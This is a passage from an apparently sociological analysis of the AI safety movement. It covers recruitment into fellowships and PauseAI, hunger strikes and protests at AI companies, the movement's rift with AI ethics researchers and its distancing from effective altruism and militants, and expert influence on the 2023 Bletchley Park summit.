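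A Dutch study described by McAdam and colleagues covers some of the missing people. Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema interviewed 114 members of the public before and after a major peace demonstration. About a quarter rejected its goals and reliably stayed away. Nearly three-quarters were possible recruits, yet only 4% of the sample, about five people, attended. With so few attendees, the exact percentage means little, but the gap between possible recruits and attendees is far too wide to be a sampling error.

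Later research has given more support to the role of friendship in recruitment than to the role of availability. Nepstad and Smith (1999), in *Rethinking Recruitment to High-Risk/Cost Activism*, studied Nicaragua Exchange, a solidarity organisation in the American peace movement of the 1980s. They confirmed that personal ties mattered but questioned whether availability did. They argued that McAdam's model underrates people's ability to get round obstacles, as when a parent finds someone to look after the children or an employee asks for leave.

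Gundelach and Toubøl surveyed the Danish movement that helped refugees in 2015, when at least 21,000 of them crossed the border in under a month. Most of the work was safe. Of 2,283 respondents, 1,838 had liked or shared Facebook posts, while 36 had hidden refugees from the authorities. Emotional reactions, personal networks and basic values best predicted the safe activities. Earlier activism and a feeling of responsibility for refugees best predicted the risky ones, and values mattered there only through that feeling. But taking part can itself make people feel responsible, and it is hard to tell from a survey of people who are already active which came first.

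A career in AI safety differs somewhat from all of these cases because it demands a lot but carries little risk. The friends who got students onto the bus to Mississippi helped them face danger. A student choosing between a safety fellowship and a software job needs information, skills and a way to pay the rent more than she needs courage.

### From a reading list to a payroll

The usual route into AI safety starts with reading, perhaps *Superintelligence* or a few posts on LessWrong. Most people go no further than this reading, which costs almost nothing and can be done at night by someone with a demanding job and children.

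The next step is often a university group that discusses set readings each week and sometimes holds a weekend retreat. McAdam and colleagues call this kind of setting a "micro-mobilization context", meaning a small group in which people work out together what is wrong and are organised enough to do something about it. Their best-known example is the four students in Greensboro, North Carolina, whose dormitory-room talks led to the lunch-counter sit-ins of 1960. Someone who reads *Superintelligence* with six friends comes away with an opinion, as a solitary reader would, but also has a weekly appointment and people who will notice if she stops coming. Students can make this commitment more easily than most adults, and they live close together, which is one reason McAdam and colleagues give for expecting universities to keep producing movements.

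The next step is career advice. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit with roots in effective altruism and named after the number of hours in a typical career, advises people on how to do the most good through their work and has long treated AI risk as a priority. Career advice has no real equivalent in Freedom Summer, whose volunteers could go back to college in September. An adviser asks a student to consider changing what she does for the next forty years, and can tell her which organisations are hiring and whom to talk to.

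Some students then join a fellowship such as MATS, where they do research under an experienced mentor and receive a stipend funded by the donors described earlier. A single MATS cohort is about a sixth the size of the whole technical field by McAleese's count, so the people who choose the fellows have considerable influence over who becomes a researcher. Fellows who do well can then apply for jobs at research nonprofits, government institutes or AI companies, often with a reference from their mentor.

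By the time someone applies for such a fellowship, she may well belong to a group, have done some work for the cause and know other applicants. These things distinguished the applicants who went to Mississippi from those who withdrew, so McAdam's model describes the route to a fellowship well. But it can't explain admission, because a competitive fellowship itself rejects most of the applicants who don't end up taking part. A student with many friends in AI safety may get in because they encouraged her to apply, because they taught her what the selectors wanted, or because she had the ability that also helps people make friends in the field. To repeat McAdam's test, a researcher would have to compare people who accepted a place with people who declined one, and ask how many friends each had in the field beforehand.

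Availability also matters more at some steps than at others. It hardly matters for reading, but it matters a great deal in the months between the student group and the first stipend, when a recruit has to learn machine learning, attempt a small research project and write applications, usually unpaid. An undergraduate can do this instead of a summer job, but a 38-year-old programmer with a mortgage would have to do it after work, and the stipend might then be a large pay cut.

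### A salary, €175 a month and a hunger strike

For people who can get one, a job on a safety team at a leading AI company is the form of participation that requires the least sacrifice. It pays well, carries little physical or legal risk, and may come with shares, which have made many Anthropic employees rich. The job can carry a moral burden, since some people who share the employees' fears think the company is helping to bring about the disaster they fear. But a parent can take it without asking the family to give anything up.

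Unlike people in safety jobs, unpaid campaigners need another way to support themselves. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, Joep Meindertsma founded the group in Utrecht in May 2023 after putting his job on hold because he could no longer ignore the risk. Its first action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. A year later it was coordinating protests in thirteen countries, mostly with volunteers. Meindertsma removed the constraint of his job himself, as Nepstad and Smith would expect, though this is presumably easier for people with savings or a profession they can return to.

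Most volunteers keep working or studying. PauseAI US has advertised for local group leaders who can give five to ten hours a week, which people can fit around a full-time job, though less easily if they also have a baby. Its summer internship follows the academic calendar and has welcomed both undergraduates with a few months of campus organising and campaigners with decades of experience. Both groups fit McAdam's account of who joins movements, since the undergraduates have time and the veterans have a history of activism.

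In December 2025, PauseAI also appealed for €21,000 to pay ten volunteers €175 a month throughout 2026. It described the stipend as the difference between sending a few emails and leading a chapter. By January, 46 donations had brought in about €10,600, roughly half the target. At €15 an hour, €175 pays for less than twelve hours a month. For a Dutch or British volunteer, this can cover train fares and perhaps one lost shift, but it can't replace a wage. It would go further in Kenya or Nigeria, where PauseAI has chapters. In richer countries, the stipend probably helps mainly people who could already almost afford to give the time.

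A hunger strike is a far greater sacrifice than either. On 23 November 2026 Elliot Callender stopped eating outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. He was 22 and was still there on the tenth day, according to Pho's *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (2026). He was protesting against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) lists eight conditions, any one of which would end the fast. Anthropic could meet one by itself, by putting a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products. Others, such as a treaty to halt AI research, depend on governments. Callender would also stop if his health fell below limits he had set in advance, which reduced the risk but still left it serious.

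Davis (2026) notes in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI* that Callender had demonstrated against both Anthropic and OpenAI in the months before his hunger strike. Those earlier protests fit McAdam's view, and Gundelach and Toubøl's finding, that people usually come to risky activism through safer kinds. Others could join the strike at several levels of commitment. Sky Parker joined for a planned four-day fast, and on Thanksgiving several more people skipped one dinner and sat with Callender at a table of empty plates.

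The hunger strikes of September 2025 fit the theory less well. Guido Reichstadter began one outside Anthropic's office after delivering a letter that asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to stop developing the most advanced AI, and he fasted for 30 days. TechSpot reports that his example inspired Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, to start another outside Google DeepMind's London headquarters, which ended sooner. If Trazzi was responding to the example of someone he barely knew, then a public act can sometimes draw people into the kind of protest that McAdam thought required close personal ties. By 2026 Trazzi was an organiser with Stop the AI Race, and Futurism reported that nearly 200 people, including former technology workers and researchers, joined a protest it held at Anthropic. Few people seem to move from the expert side of the cause to street protest as he did, perhaps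 because the expert side pays better.

Legal risk also varies from person to person. Researchers and local residents protested at Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November 2026, the day its shares began trading, and police arrested some of them (Katsuyama, 2026, *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*). An arrest may matter little to a retired American with no employer to worry about, but it could end the career of a foreign doctoral student on a visa. AI research has many such students, and their absence from a blockade is poor evidence of what they believe.

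### What pay changes

Full-time employment, the first constraint on McAdam's list, keeps people out of a movement that needs volunteers. When the movement employs people, their job is how they take part. If the salary is high enough, marriage and children are no longer much of an obstacle either. Resource mobilization theory would lead us to expect this, because money increases the supply of labour partly by making busy people available.

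Salaries remove the need for availability only for those who are hired. Everyone else still has to find the time to become employable. Stipends for beginners help if they come early enough and are large enough to live on. If they removed the need for availability altogether, fellows would be as likely to have children as other people of the same age and profession. If fellows are mostly single people in their twenties, either the money comes too late or the programmes prefer recruits who resemble their founders.

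Pay does less to reduce risk. A donor could fund lawyers and bail, but money can't remove the medical danger of a month without food, and offering to pay someone to accept that danger would look grotesque.

It is also unclear whether people who are paid for this work count as activists. Mancur Olson proposed rewarding only those who take part, so that people would be less tempted to leave the work to others. A salary is one such reward, but some people may join for the salary. McAdam and colleagues mention a more suspicious view, that some professions are themselves social movements that aim to create and defend markets for their members' services. A critic could say the same of AI safety researchers, since their jobs depend on other people continuing to think AI is dangerous.

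This objection is weaker for technical AI safety researchers, most of whom could earn as much or more by making AI systems more capable and so have little financial reason to pretend to be afraid. It is stronger for people in policy and field-building jobs, whose skills are harder to sell to an AI company. McAdam and colleagues also cite large surveys of voluntary associations and environmental groups, in which fellowship and belief in the cause explained membership better than private rewards did. Most of those members were paying dues, though, and salaried staff may well be different.

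It seems reasonable to count people as activists if they make a sacrifice for the cause that they could have avoided. An engineer who leaves a high salary for a small nonprofit qualifies even though she is paid. It is hard to tell whether a safety researcher at a leading company does, because the job would be attractive to someone who believed none of the movement's arguments. She may be just as committed as a hunger striker, but taking a well-paid job isn't evidence of it. So we can't tell from the headcounts in the previous section how many of the people working on AI safety would carry on if the grants stopped.

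### Whether the arguments choose the recruits

Many people in AI safety would consider friends and free time beside the point. They would say they changed their plans because they read an argument and could not find a mistake in it. Callender's actions, for example, depend on his reasoning. Two of his eight conditions were that he might find a better use for his time and that somebody might produce a credible new account of how agents make decisions. A striking miner would be unlikely to make his return to work depend on the second.

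Belief clearly affects who joins, since people don't fast for ten days over a danger they think is imaginary. Freedom Summer can't show that belief doesn't matter, because everyone in McAdam's data had already applied. The Dutch study is more useful here because it started with the public. It suggests that far more people share a movement's beliefs than ever act on them. The same appears to be true of AI safety. Pho describes a gap between the movement's urgency and its openness to drastic measures, although some people surely hold back because they think a hunger strike would achieve nothing.

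It is also hard to tell whether the argument or the friends drew recruits in, because they often find both in the same place. Members of a reading group may go along with the discussion leader, or skim the text and leave with its conclusion but not its reasoning. Years later they may sincerely remember being persuaded by a book. Other people are convinced alone and then look for company. Memoirs and surveys of established researchers won't show which happened, because in both cases the person ends up with the belief and the friends.

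Student groups could provide a better test, because they often collapse when an organiser graduates, which is close to an accident for the next year's students. Those students can read the same books and websites as earlier students and apply for the same fellowships, but they have nobody to discuss the ideas with. If as many of them still go into AI safety, students are joining mostly because of the arguments. If the number drops sharply and recovers when somebody restarts the group, then without a group, many people who would have found the arguments convincing never get far enough to act on them.

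## The quarrel with AI ethics and the distance from effective altruism and militants

A student who joins an AI safety group learns its arguments and also whom it considers outsiders. Sociologists study this as collective identity, a shared sense of "we" that members build, defend and act from. According to *Collective Identity and Social Movements* (Polletta and Jasper, 2001), scholars took up the idea to fill gaps in resource mobilization and political process accounts. For example, grants and political openings can't easily explain why two groups that both want to restrain AI companies would attack each other.

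Verta Taylor and Nancy Whittier's *Collective Identity in Social Movement Communities* (1992) developed a well-known version of the idea from a study of lesbian feminism in the United States. It divided collective identity into boundaries, consciousness and negotiation. Boundaries separate members from everyone else, and lesbian feminists drew them partly by opening their own bookshops and holding their own music festivals. Consciousness is members' shared understanding of their situation and its causes. Negotiation is living by that understanding every day and pressing other people to accept it.

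All of this has counterparts in AI safety. Members read the same forums, believe that AI could end humanity and that most people have not faced this, and argue about whether a decent person can work for an AI company. The comparison is loose because Taylor and Whittier wrote about women resisting domination, while many people in AI safety have elite degrees and rich donors. Their point about outsiders applies better. Ghaziani (2011) calls it conventional wisdom that an "us" becomes more solid when set against a "them".

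Boundary work is the effort to define who or what belongs to a group or counts as science. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, studied how scientists described science in public, whereas philosophers had long looked for the features that make it unique. He found that scientists' descriptions changed depending on whom they were competing with. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall presented science as empirical and useful when competing with the Church, and as abstract and pure when competing with engineers. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, anatomists shut out the phrenologists, who read character from bumps on the skull. The phrenologist George Combe could not get a university chair or a section of his own at the British Association. Physiologists still adopted some phrenological ideas while excluding Combe.

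Gieryn expected boundary work when members of a profession expand into territory that others claim, want to keep authority and money from rivals within the profession, or want to avoid blame for what outsiders do with their work. He did not think this made scientists dishonest, since science is both useful and abstract and Tyndall was choosing which quality to mention.

### The pause letter and its unwilling sources

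AI ethics researchers had been at odds with AI safety for several years when the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter in March 2023. More than 30,000 people signed it (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, *Views on AI aren't binary*, 2024). The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models, whose authors objected. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, had overseen ethical AI research at Google. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, she complained that the letter took questionable ideas for granted and said, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't ..."

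In a joint statement, Mitchell, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major endorsed a few of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for AI-generated media. But they thought fear of imagined digital minds had overshadowed these proposals. They wanted regulators to make companies disclose their training data, answer for the harm their systems do and stop exploiting workers.

People on the safety side separated their concerns from those of AI ethics just as firmly. *Whose Safety?* recounts an interviewer asking Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, about dangers such as biometric surveillance. He replied that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter".

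It would be easy to treat all this as a fight over status, but the two sides also disagree about a fact. Bristow and colleagues suggest that the root difference may be how likely each side thinks it is that AI systems will escape human control. Someone who puts the chance near zero will see safety grants as a waste and wonder what the donors are really after. Someone who puts it at 10% will think that work on biased hiring software is like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. Neither needs a professional interest to feel strongly. (The ethics side's charge that AI progress was mostly hype has aged badly, given how much more capable the models of 2026 are than GPT-4.)

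Still, the disagreement does not fully explain the quarrel. Bristow and colleagues find that both sides distrust the companies' promises to behave responsibly, want strong regulation and support many of the same policies. The two sides could have campaigned together while arguing about probabilities, but people on one side called language models "spicy autocorrect", and people on the other dismissed discrimination as a "pet issue". Bristow and colleagues worry about sorting, in which people's opinions match their camp's so closely that nobody is left whom both camps trust.

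### TESCREAL and the replies

In 2024 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published a more sweeping attack. It was aimed at seven overlapping ideologies that they call "TESCREAL": transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Some of these look forward to minds far superior to today's, and longtermism puts great moral weight on the distant future. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, offers the argument as an explanation of why companies want artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

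Gebru and Torres trace the values behind the pursuit of AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century, which ranked people by intelligence and hoped to breed better people. They argue that the old prejudices survive among people building AGI. In their account, these builders' systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" helps companies avoid accountability. On this view, those who long for AGI and those who fear it belong to the same movement, because a technology that could create paradise could also destroy everyone. Gebru and Torres recommend that researchers give up on AGI and instead build systems for defined tasks, which they can test.

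The label caught on among critics and others. Truthdig noted that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wants AI development to go faster, described himself on Twitter for a while as a "TESCREAList".

Andreessen's enthusiasm is hard to reconcile with the theory, because Eliezer Yudkowsky, another supposed TESCREAList, wants to halt AI research indefinitely. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts that the two men share assumptions, such as that human minds are not unique and that AI will shape the future more than almost anything else. But Republicans and Democrats also share assumptions, including the belief that voters should choose their leaders, and nobody infers that they have one programme. Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all. Many effective altruists fear advanced AI without wanting to become posthuman.

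Brennan also argues that the real dispute is about facts. Someone who expects AI to threaten human survival within thirty years will worry about it without any special theory of the value of future people, since most people alive today hope to be around then. This seems right, and it weakens the genealogy considerably. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, both eugenicists, developed the correlation coefficient, and researchers in AI ethics still use it. The origin of an idea can't show whether AI systems will escape control.

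Members' backgrounds might help explain what a movement overlooks, though. People who mostly come from secure backgrounds may find it easier to imagine a catastrophe that kills everyone than one that harms only other people. Gebru and Torres would have a stronger case if they claimed only this, and researchers can partly check it by reading what the field publishes.

### How far apart the two literatures are

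*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* measures the separation through co-authorship. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. After a language model discarded false matches, 6,442 papers remained. A paper counted as pure safety or pure ethics if it matched only one list, and about 10% were mixed. In the main analysis, which covered the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same category.

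That number probably overstates the divide, because Roytburg and Miller label authors by the same papers that link them. If a pure safety researcher writes one ethics paper with a colleague from the other side, its keywords make her a mixed author. So nobody in the pure safety group can have a co-author in the pure ethics group, however much the two communities collaborate. Mixed authors make up 51% of the network, which is hard to reconcile with a complete split between the communities.

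The study's evidence that the links are fragile is also weak. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, the most central 1% no longer carried any of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. But the same thing happened in the randomised networks they used for comparison.

A better measure is the share of safety–ethics pairs connected by a chain of at most five co-authorships. This was 16.9%, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled at random. The labelling rule may inflate this gap too, but by less, because a chain of five can pass through mixed authors. The two communities do seem moderately further apart than they would be by chance.

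In *Whose Safety?*, Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by topic. Safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of accepted papers, and overtook ethics papers, which stayed between 5% and 7%. Only 11% of safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities.

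Part of this contrast comes from the definitions. Silva and Oduro classified most work on biased language models as ethics, and they did not count catastrophic risk as a harm to people. They acknowledge the first problem and address it by separately counting the vocabulary papers used. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described racial harm in the language of safety, even though some of the others had found that toxicity filters, a safety measure, work badly for speakers of African American English.

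In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that many researchers treat the field too narrowly. Researchers usually define AI safety as work to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, which would include harm from biased hiring software, stolen artwork and surveillance. In practice, many of them focus on catastrophes from future systems and leave the other harms to others. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want practice to follow the definition. They argue that the broad definition explains why philosophical work on power-seeking machines and technical work on detecting unusual inputs belong to one field, since both aim to prevent harm. They also expect it to prevent more harm, because projects would compete on their merits and governments would hear from a wider range of experts.

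A donor could accept all this and still fund the same work, because if extinction is the worst harm and nobody else is working on it, a field devoted to harm in general should still spend heavily on preventing extinction. Harding and Kirk-Giannini have a stronger case about who gets to advise governments, since an official seeking advice on "AI safety" will invite the people associated with that term.

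AI safety researchers keep their distance from ethics because they see catastrophe as more urgent, but Silva and Oduro's count shows that they have published very little at these conferences that is directly about catastrophe. Papers on controlling AI systems, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, and biological risk came to 28 in six years, or 1.3% of the safety total. Much of the rest may help prevent catastrophe indirectly, and the count leaves out work that companies and forums publish.

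### Effective altruism after FTX

Safety researchers could treat AI ethics as a rival field, but effective altruism had supplied many of their colleagues and much of their money. They needed to distance themselves from it when FTX went bankrupt. On 11 November 2022, the day of the filing, the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, wrote on Twitter that if people at FTX had committed fraud, they had "entirely abandoned the principles of the effective altruism community". This was Gieryn's third kind of boundary work, because MacAskill put Sam Bankman-Fried outside the movement so that its principles were not to blame for what he had done.

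Others soon distanced themselves from effective altruism. In 2023 Sam Altman called it an "incredibly flawed movement", the Wall Street Journal reported. In 2025 Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told Wired, "I don't identify with that terminology." She thought the term was a bit outdated. Her husband, Holden Karnofsky, had co-founded Open Philanthropy and by then worked at Anthropic.

Little besides the effective altruist label seems to have changed. Transformer reports that many of AI safety's best-known figures still speak at effective altruist conferences and share donors. Amodei may well have been sincere, since people often drop a label and keep the beliefs, and some at Anthropic may never have liked the label.

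Avoiding the name "effective altruism" has advantages, because the label loses AI safety support in Silicon Valley and on the left in Washington. A former Biden official told Politico that Silicon Valley sees effective altruists as "one step to the right of Elizabeth Warren", a senator known for wanting to regulate big companies, while the left in Washington regards them as the devil. The label probably matters much less among the wider public. Akshyae Singh, who runs a programme for people making videos about AI safety, told Transformer that people elsewhere usually respond, "Who are you guys?"

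Distance from effective altruism may also answer the wrong complaint. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews with 17 experts in 2023 and early 2024, asked what mistakes the AI safety community had made. Common answers were that it was too insular, that it put people off with weird or extreme views, and that it had supported the leading AI companies and so contributed to a race between them. These criticisms came from people who shared some of the community's concern, since all 17 took existential risk at least somewhat seriously. One of them, Daniel Filan, said that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong". A company can't answer that objection by denying any connection to effective altruism.

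### The attack on Altman's home

On 10 April 2026, between three and four in the morning, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old, Daniel Moreno-Gama, at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly tried to break the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the place down. He had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server over two years, including one in December 2025 in which he wrote that it was "time to actually act".

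PauseAI replied that "violence against anyone is antithetical to everything we stand for". It also said that he had never been a member and that none of his messages had explicitly called for violence. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that months earlier he had joined the online forum of Stop AI, a smaller group that uses civil disobedience, and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. When told that it would, he stopped posting. The rule kept talk of violence off the forum, but it also ended any influence the members might have had on him.

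Both groups had distanced themselves from militants before. Stop AI's two founders had once been involved in PauseAI but wanted to break the law in protest. "I kicked them out," Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, told Goldman. Stop AI itself removed both founders in 2025, after one of them allegedly assaulted a fellow leader in a dispute over whether to abandon nonviolence.

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, had made a similar break with John Sherman, a podcast host it had hired to run public engagement. Little more than two weeks after his hiring, clips surfaced in which he told listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. The centre parted ways with him and said such statements did not reflect its values. Sherman regretted the wording and said he had meant that members of the public would reasonably want to shut AI down once they learned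 that companies were risking their lives.

Joshua Gamson's *Messages of Exclusion* (1997) helps explain these expulsions. Gamson studied two from the early 1990s, including the International Lesbian and Gay Association's removal of a group that defended sex between men and boys. He concluded that such disputes are best understood as public communications, and that their form depends on who is listening. The association was trying to keep its consultative status at the United Nations but lost it that year anyway, which suggests that an expulsion may not persuade its intended audience. Sherman's dismissal also looks like a message to outsiders, since the centre had presumably hired him because he could talk bluntly to ordinary people about extinction.

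Condemning violence will not satisfy some critics. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter AI Panic, agrees that Elmore has never advocated violence, but argues that anxious young people can be radicalized just by hearing that extinction is close. PauseAI can't satisfy her by expelling members, because its moderates also believe extinction is close. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, thinks it wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups, and warns that ignoring their concerns can feed resentment. Transformer adds that decades of warnings about climate catastrophe have not produced the attacks on oil executives that one might expect from Weiss-Blatt's theory. This is a fair point about how people respond on average, but it is less reassuring about an isolated reader who takes the warnings literally.

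### Whether militants help moderates

The radical flank effect is the way a movement's militants increase or reduce support for its moderates. In *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984), the sociologist Herbert Haines tested for this effect by tracking the outside income of seven civil rights organisations from 1957 to 1970. He found that moderate groups received more as other activists became more militant and riots spread, and concluded that white donors had rushed to support the leaders they found acceptable. Jenkins and Eckert's finding that foundations favoured moderates fits this well. But a donor in 1967 might also have given because the cause had won new laws or because poverty had become a national issue, and income records don't show which motive applied.

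Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg avoided that problem in 2022 by running experiments. In two online studies, 2,772 people read about a moderate group in the animal rights or climate movement and a second, more radical group. The researchers varied only the description of the second group. When that group used tactics such as destroying property, readers saw the moderates as less radical, identified with them more and supported them more. A radical agenda alone did not have this effect.

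The last result matters for PauseAI, which makes a radical demand but uses legal methods. If the experimental findings apply to AI safety, PauseAI does little to make the quieter research and policy groups look reasonable, while an attack on a house might make PauseAI look reasonable.

The experiments also made the groups easy to tell apart, but Pause AI and Stop AI have similar names. When Elmore landed in Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, people asked her about a firebomb. Moderates can gain from the contrast with radicals only if the public knows they are moderates. Condemning violence and expelling people therefore limits the damage and may also be necessary for the public to see any contrast.

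The evidence for AI is so far only circumstantial. PauseAI's London march in November 2026 was much larger than its earlier protests, so the attack did not ruin the group, but seven months of AI progress could easily account for the growth. Haines's measure, funding, is no more conclusive. Money for safety research rose steeply in 2026, as his theory would predict, but Coefficient Giving had other reasons to give more, and PauseAI was still short of money. Some strangers on social media cheered the attack, which is evidence of how they feel about billionaires but very little evidence that they support a treaty. Researchers could test the effect directly and cheaply by showing people PauseAI's demands with or without an account of the firebombing and asking whether they would sign.

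### Credibility with whom

The AI safety movement lost almost nothing by keeping militants out, because they were few and anyone who wants to meet members of Congress has to be able to say that they exclude arsonists. The movement also sacrificed little by distancing itself from effective altruism, though this probably helped little because journalists can still look up who funds whom.

The effect of the boundary with AI ethics is harder to judge. It may have helped with machine-learning researchers, who could assess a paper on how a model works internally without taking a view on racism or capitalism. In Silva and Oduro's count, 97% of safety papers appeared at mainstream technical conferences. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, told Transformer that expert credibility is one of the movement's strongest assets, and he fears that a campaign about everyone's grievances would waste it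 and draw attention away from extinction.

But there are too few technical reviewers to make up a large group of voters. Audits of deployed systems and studies of the people they affect introduce researchers to the workers, patients and tenants whom AI has already harmed, but each appears in about 1% of safety papers or fewer. Those people have reasons to join a campaign against AI companies now. The AI safety movement went without their help for years and began to seek it in earnest only in 2026, when some of its activists tried to build coalitions. It might have failed to win them over anyway, since many ethics researchers thought its central fear was a fantasy and would have turned down an invitation to work together.

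Even so, a person's or group's views on building AGI don't reliably predict which side of the boundary they are on. Gebru and Torres, on the AI ethics side, want researchers to stop trying to build AGI, which is close to what PauseAI wants. Anthropic is racing to build more powerful AI, yet hardly anyone disputes that it belongs to AI safety.

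## The Bletchley Park summit of 2023 and the influence of experts

The approval of machine-learning researchers became politically useful in 2023, when the British government wanted to know how dangerous AI was and few of its officials could answer. The theory of epistemic communities concerns such situations. Haas counts a group of experts as an epistemic community only if its members share values, causal beliefs, tests of validity and a policy aim.

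An epistemic community needs more than shared training or commitment to a cause. In Haas's example, economists are a profession, while the Keynesians among them could be an epistemic community. Haas also expects members of an epistemic community to withdraw from a policy debate if new findings undermine their beliefs about cause and effect, whereas an interest group would carry on.

Experts gain influence when a crisis or shock shows officials that they do not understand a problem. Officials may know the possible outcomes but not how likely each one is, so they cannot work out which policy would serve them, and they ask specialists. The specialists explain what causes what and who stands to lose, and officials tend to drop any option that these advisers call unworkable. Some of the specialists then take posts in ministries or international bodies, where their way of seeing the problem can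 outlast the crisis.

Haas accepts that some officials consult experts to justify a policy they have already chosen, or to share the blame if it fails. He argues that even then, the experts sometimes steer policy in a direction the officials did not intend. But he concedes that earlier research on science advice in American policy had found slight and passing effects at best. The presence of experts is therefore weak evidence of their influence. Better evidence would come from comparing what officials believed before and after the advice, or comparing countries with and without an active expert community.

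### The arms controllers and the 1972 treaty

The best-known case is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their defences against nuclear missiles. Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) traces the treaty to a group of American physicists, economists and strategists. No two nuclear powers had ever fought a nuclear war, so leaders based their expectations on abstract models. Predictions about human extinction from AI also have to rely on such models, because there is no past case to study.

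The models suggested that two countries that leave themselves open to retaliation may be safer than two that defend themselves. Suppose a country builds interceptors that can shoot down a few incoming missiles. If it strikes first and destroys most of the enemy's missiles on the ground, the interceptors might cope with the rest. Both sides then have more reason to strike early in a crisis, and even before one, the undefended side has a reason to build more missiles. Adler notes that most senior officers found theories of this kind "odd".

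The scientists reached officials by sitting on government committees. Jerome Wiesner, for example, was staff director of a 1957 study of American defences, which convinced him that no defence could really protect the population in a nuclear war. He then joined the President's Science Advisory Committee and later became John F. Kennedy's science adviser. In Adler's account, the American government based its negotiations on the experts' ideas, which then spread to the Soviet Union. In 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that missile defences would make both countries less safe. Kosygin rejected the argument, but five years later his government signed a treaty based on it.

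*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) offers a less flattering explanation, that the treaty's supporters managed to serve disarmament, stability and military advantage at once. The experts' theory was about stability, so if the other two purposes also won votes, the treaty may owe something to people who had never accepted the theory. Protesters helped as well. The peace group SANE had a radically different idea of peace from the arms controllers, but Adler notes that it sometimes helped them.

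Some people close to AI safety have studied this case for guidance. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum recommended Adler's article, described the scientists and strategists in it as similar in many ways to effective altruists, and concluded that expert communities can greatly influence powerful institutions "through strategic action". The lesson is sensible, but applying it makes the theory harder to test, because a group that has read Haas and Adler may set out to look like an epistemic community.

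### From a one-sentence statement to Bletchley Park

The British government had heard the argument for AI safety before ChatGPT existed. In its National AI Strategy of September 2021, it said it took seriously the long-term risk from artificial general intelligence whose aims did not match people's. Oxford and Cambridge had research centres on existential risk by then. Yet the strategy created no safety institute, and in March 2023 the government promised "a pro-innovation approach" in a white paper on regulation. In April it gave £100 million to a new Foundation Model Taskforce, mainly to help Britain build and adopt AI systems like the one behind ChatGPT.

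On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of three AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Downing Street's summary of the meeting listed existential threats among the risks discussed. Six days later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. All three executives signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks.

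Sunak announced the summit on 7 June. On 18 June the government named Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair of the taskforce. Two months earlier, he had published a Financial Times essay that called for slowing the race to "God-like AI". By September the taskforce was called the Frontier AI Taskforce, and its first progress report listed Bengio and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano on its advisory board. The taskforce's partners included the Center for AI Safety and ARC Evals, a group that had tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before OpenAI released it. Matt Clifford, another technology investor, and the diplomat Jonathan Black prepared the summit as Sunak's representatives.

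In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park warning that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Leading companies agreed to let governments test their models, and the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute.

These events follow Haas's steps closely. ChatGPT supplied the shock, ministers asked for advice, their advisers defined the problem, and several people who held the advisers' view went to work for the state. The change in the taskforce is the most telling part. Its £100 million came from the government and was there before Hogarth arrived, so new money can't explain why a body meant to build and adopt AI turned to testing it for dangers. Its leadership had changed. (Ministers who chose the author of that essay had presumably begun to change their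 minds already, so his appointment may have been a result of the new policy as much as a cause.)

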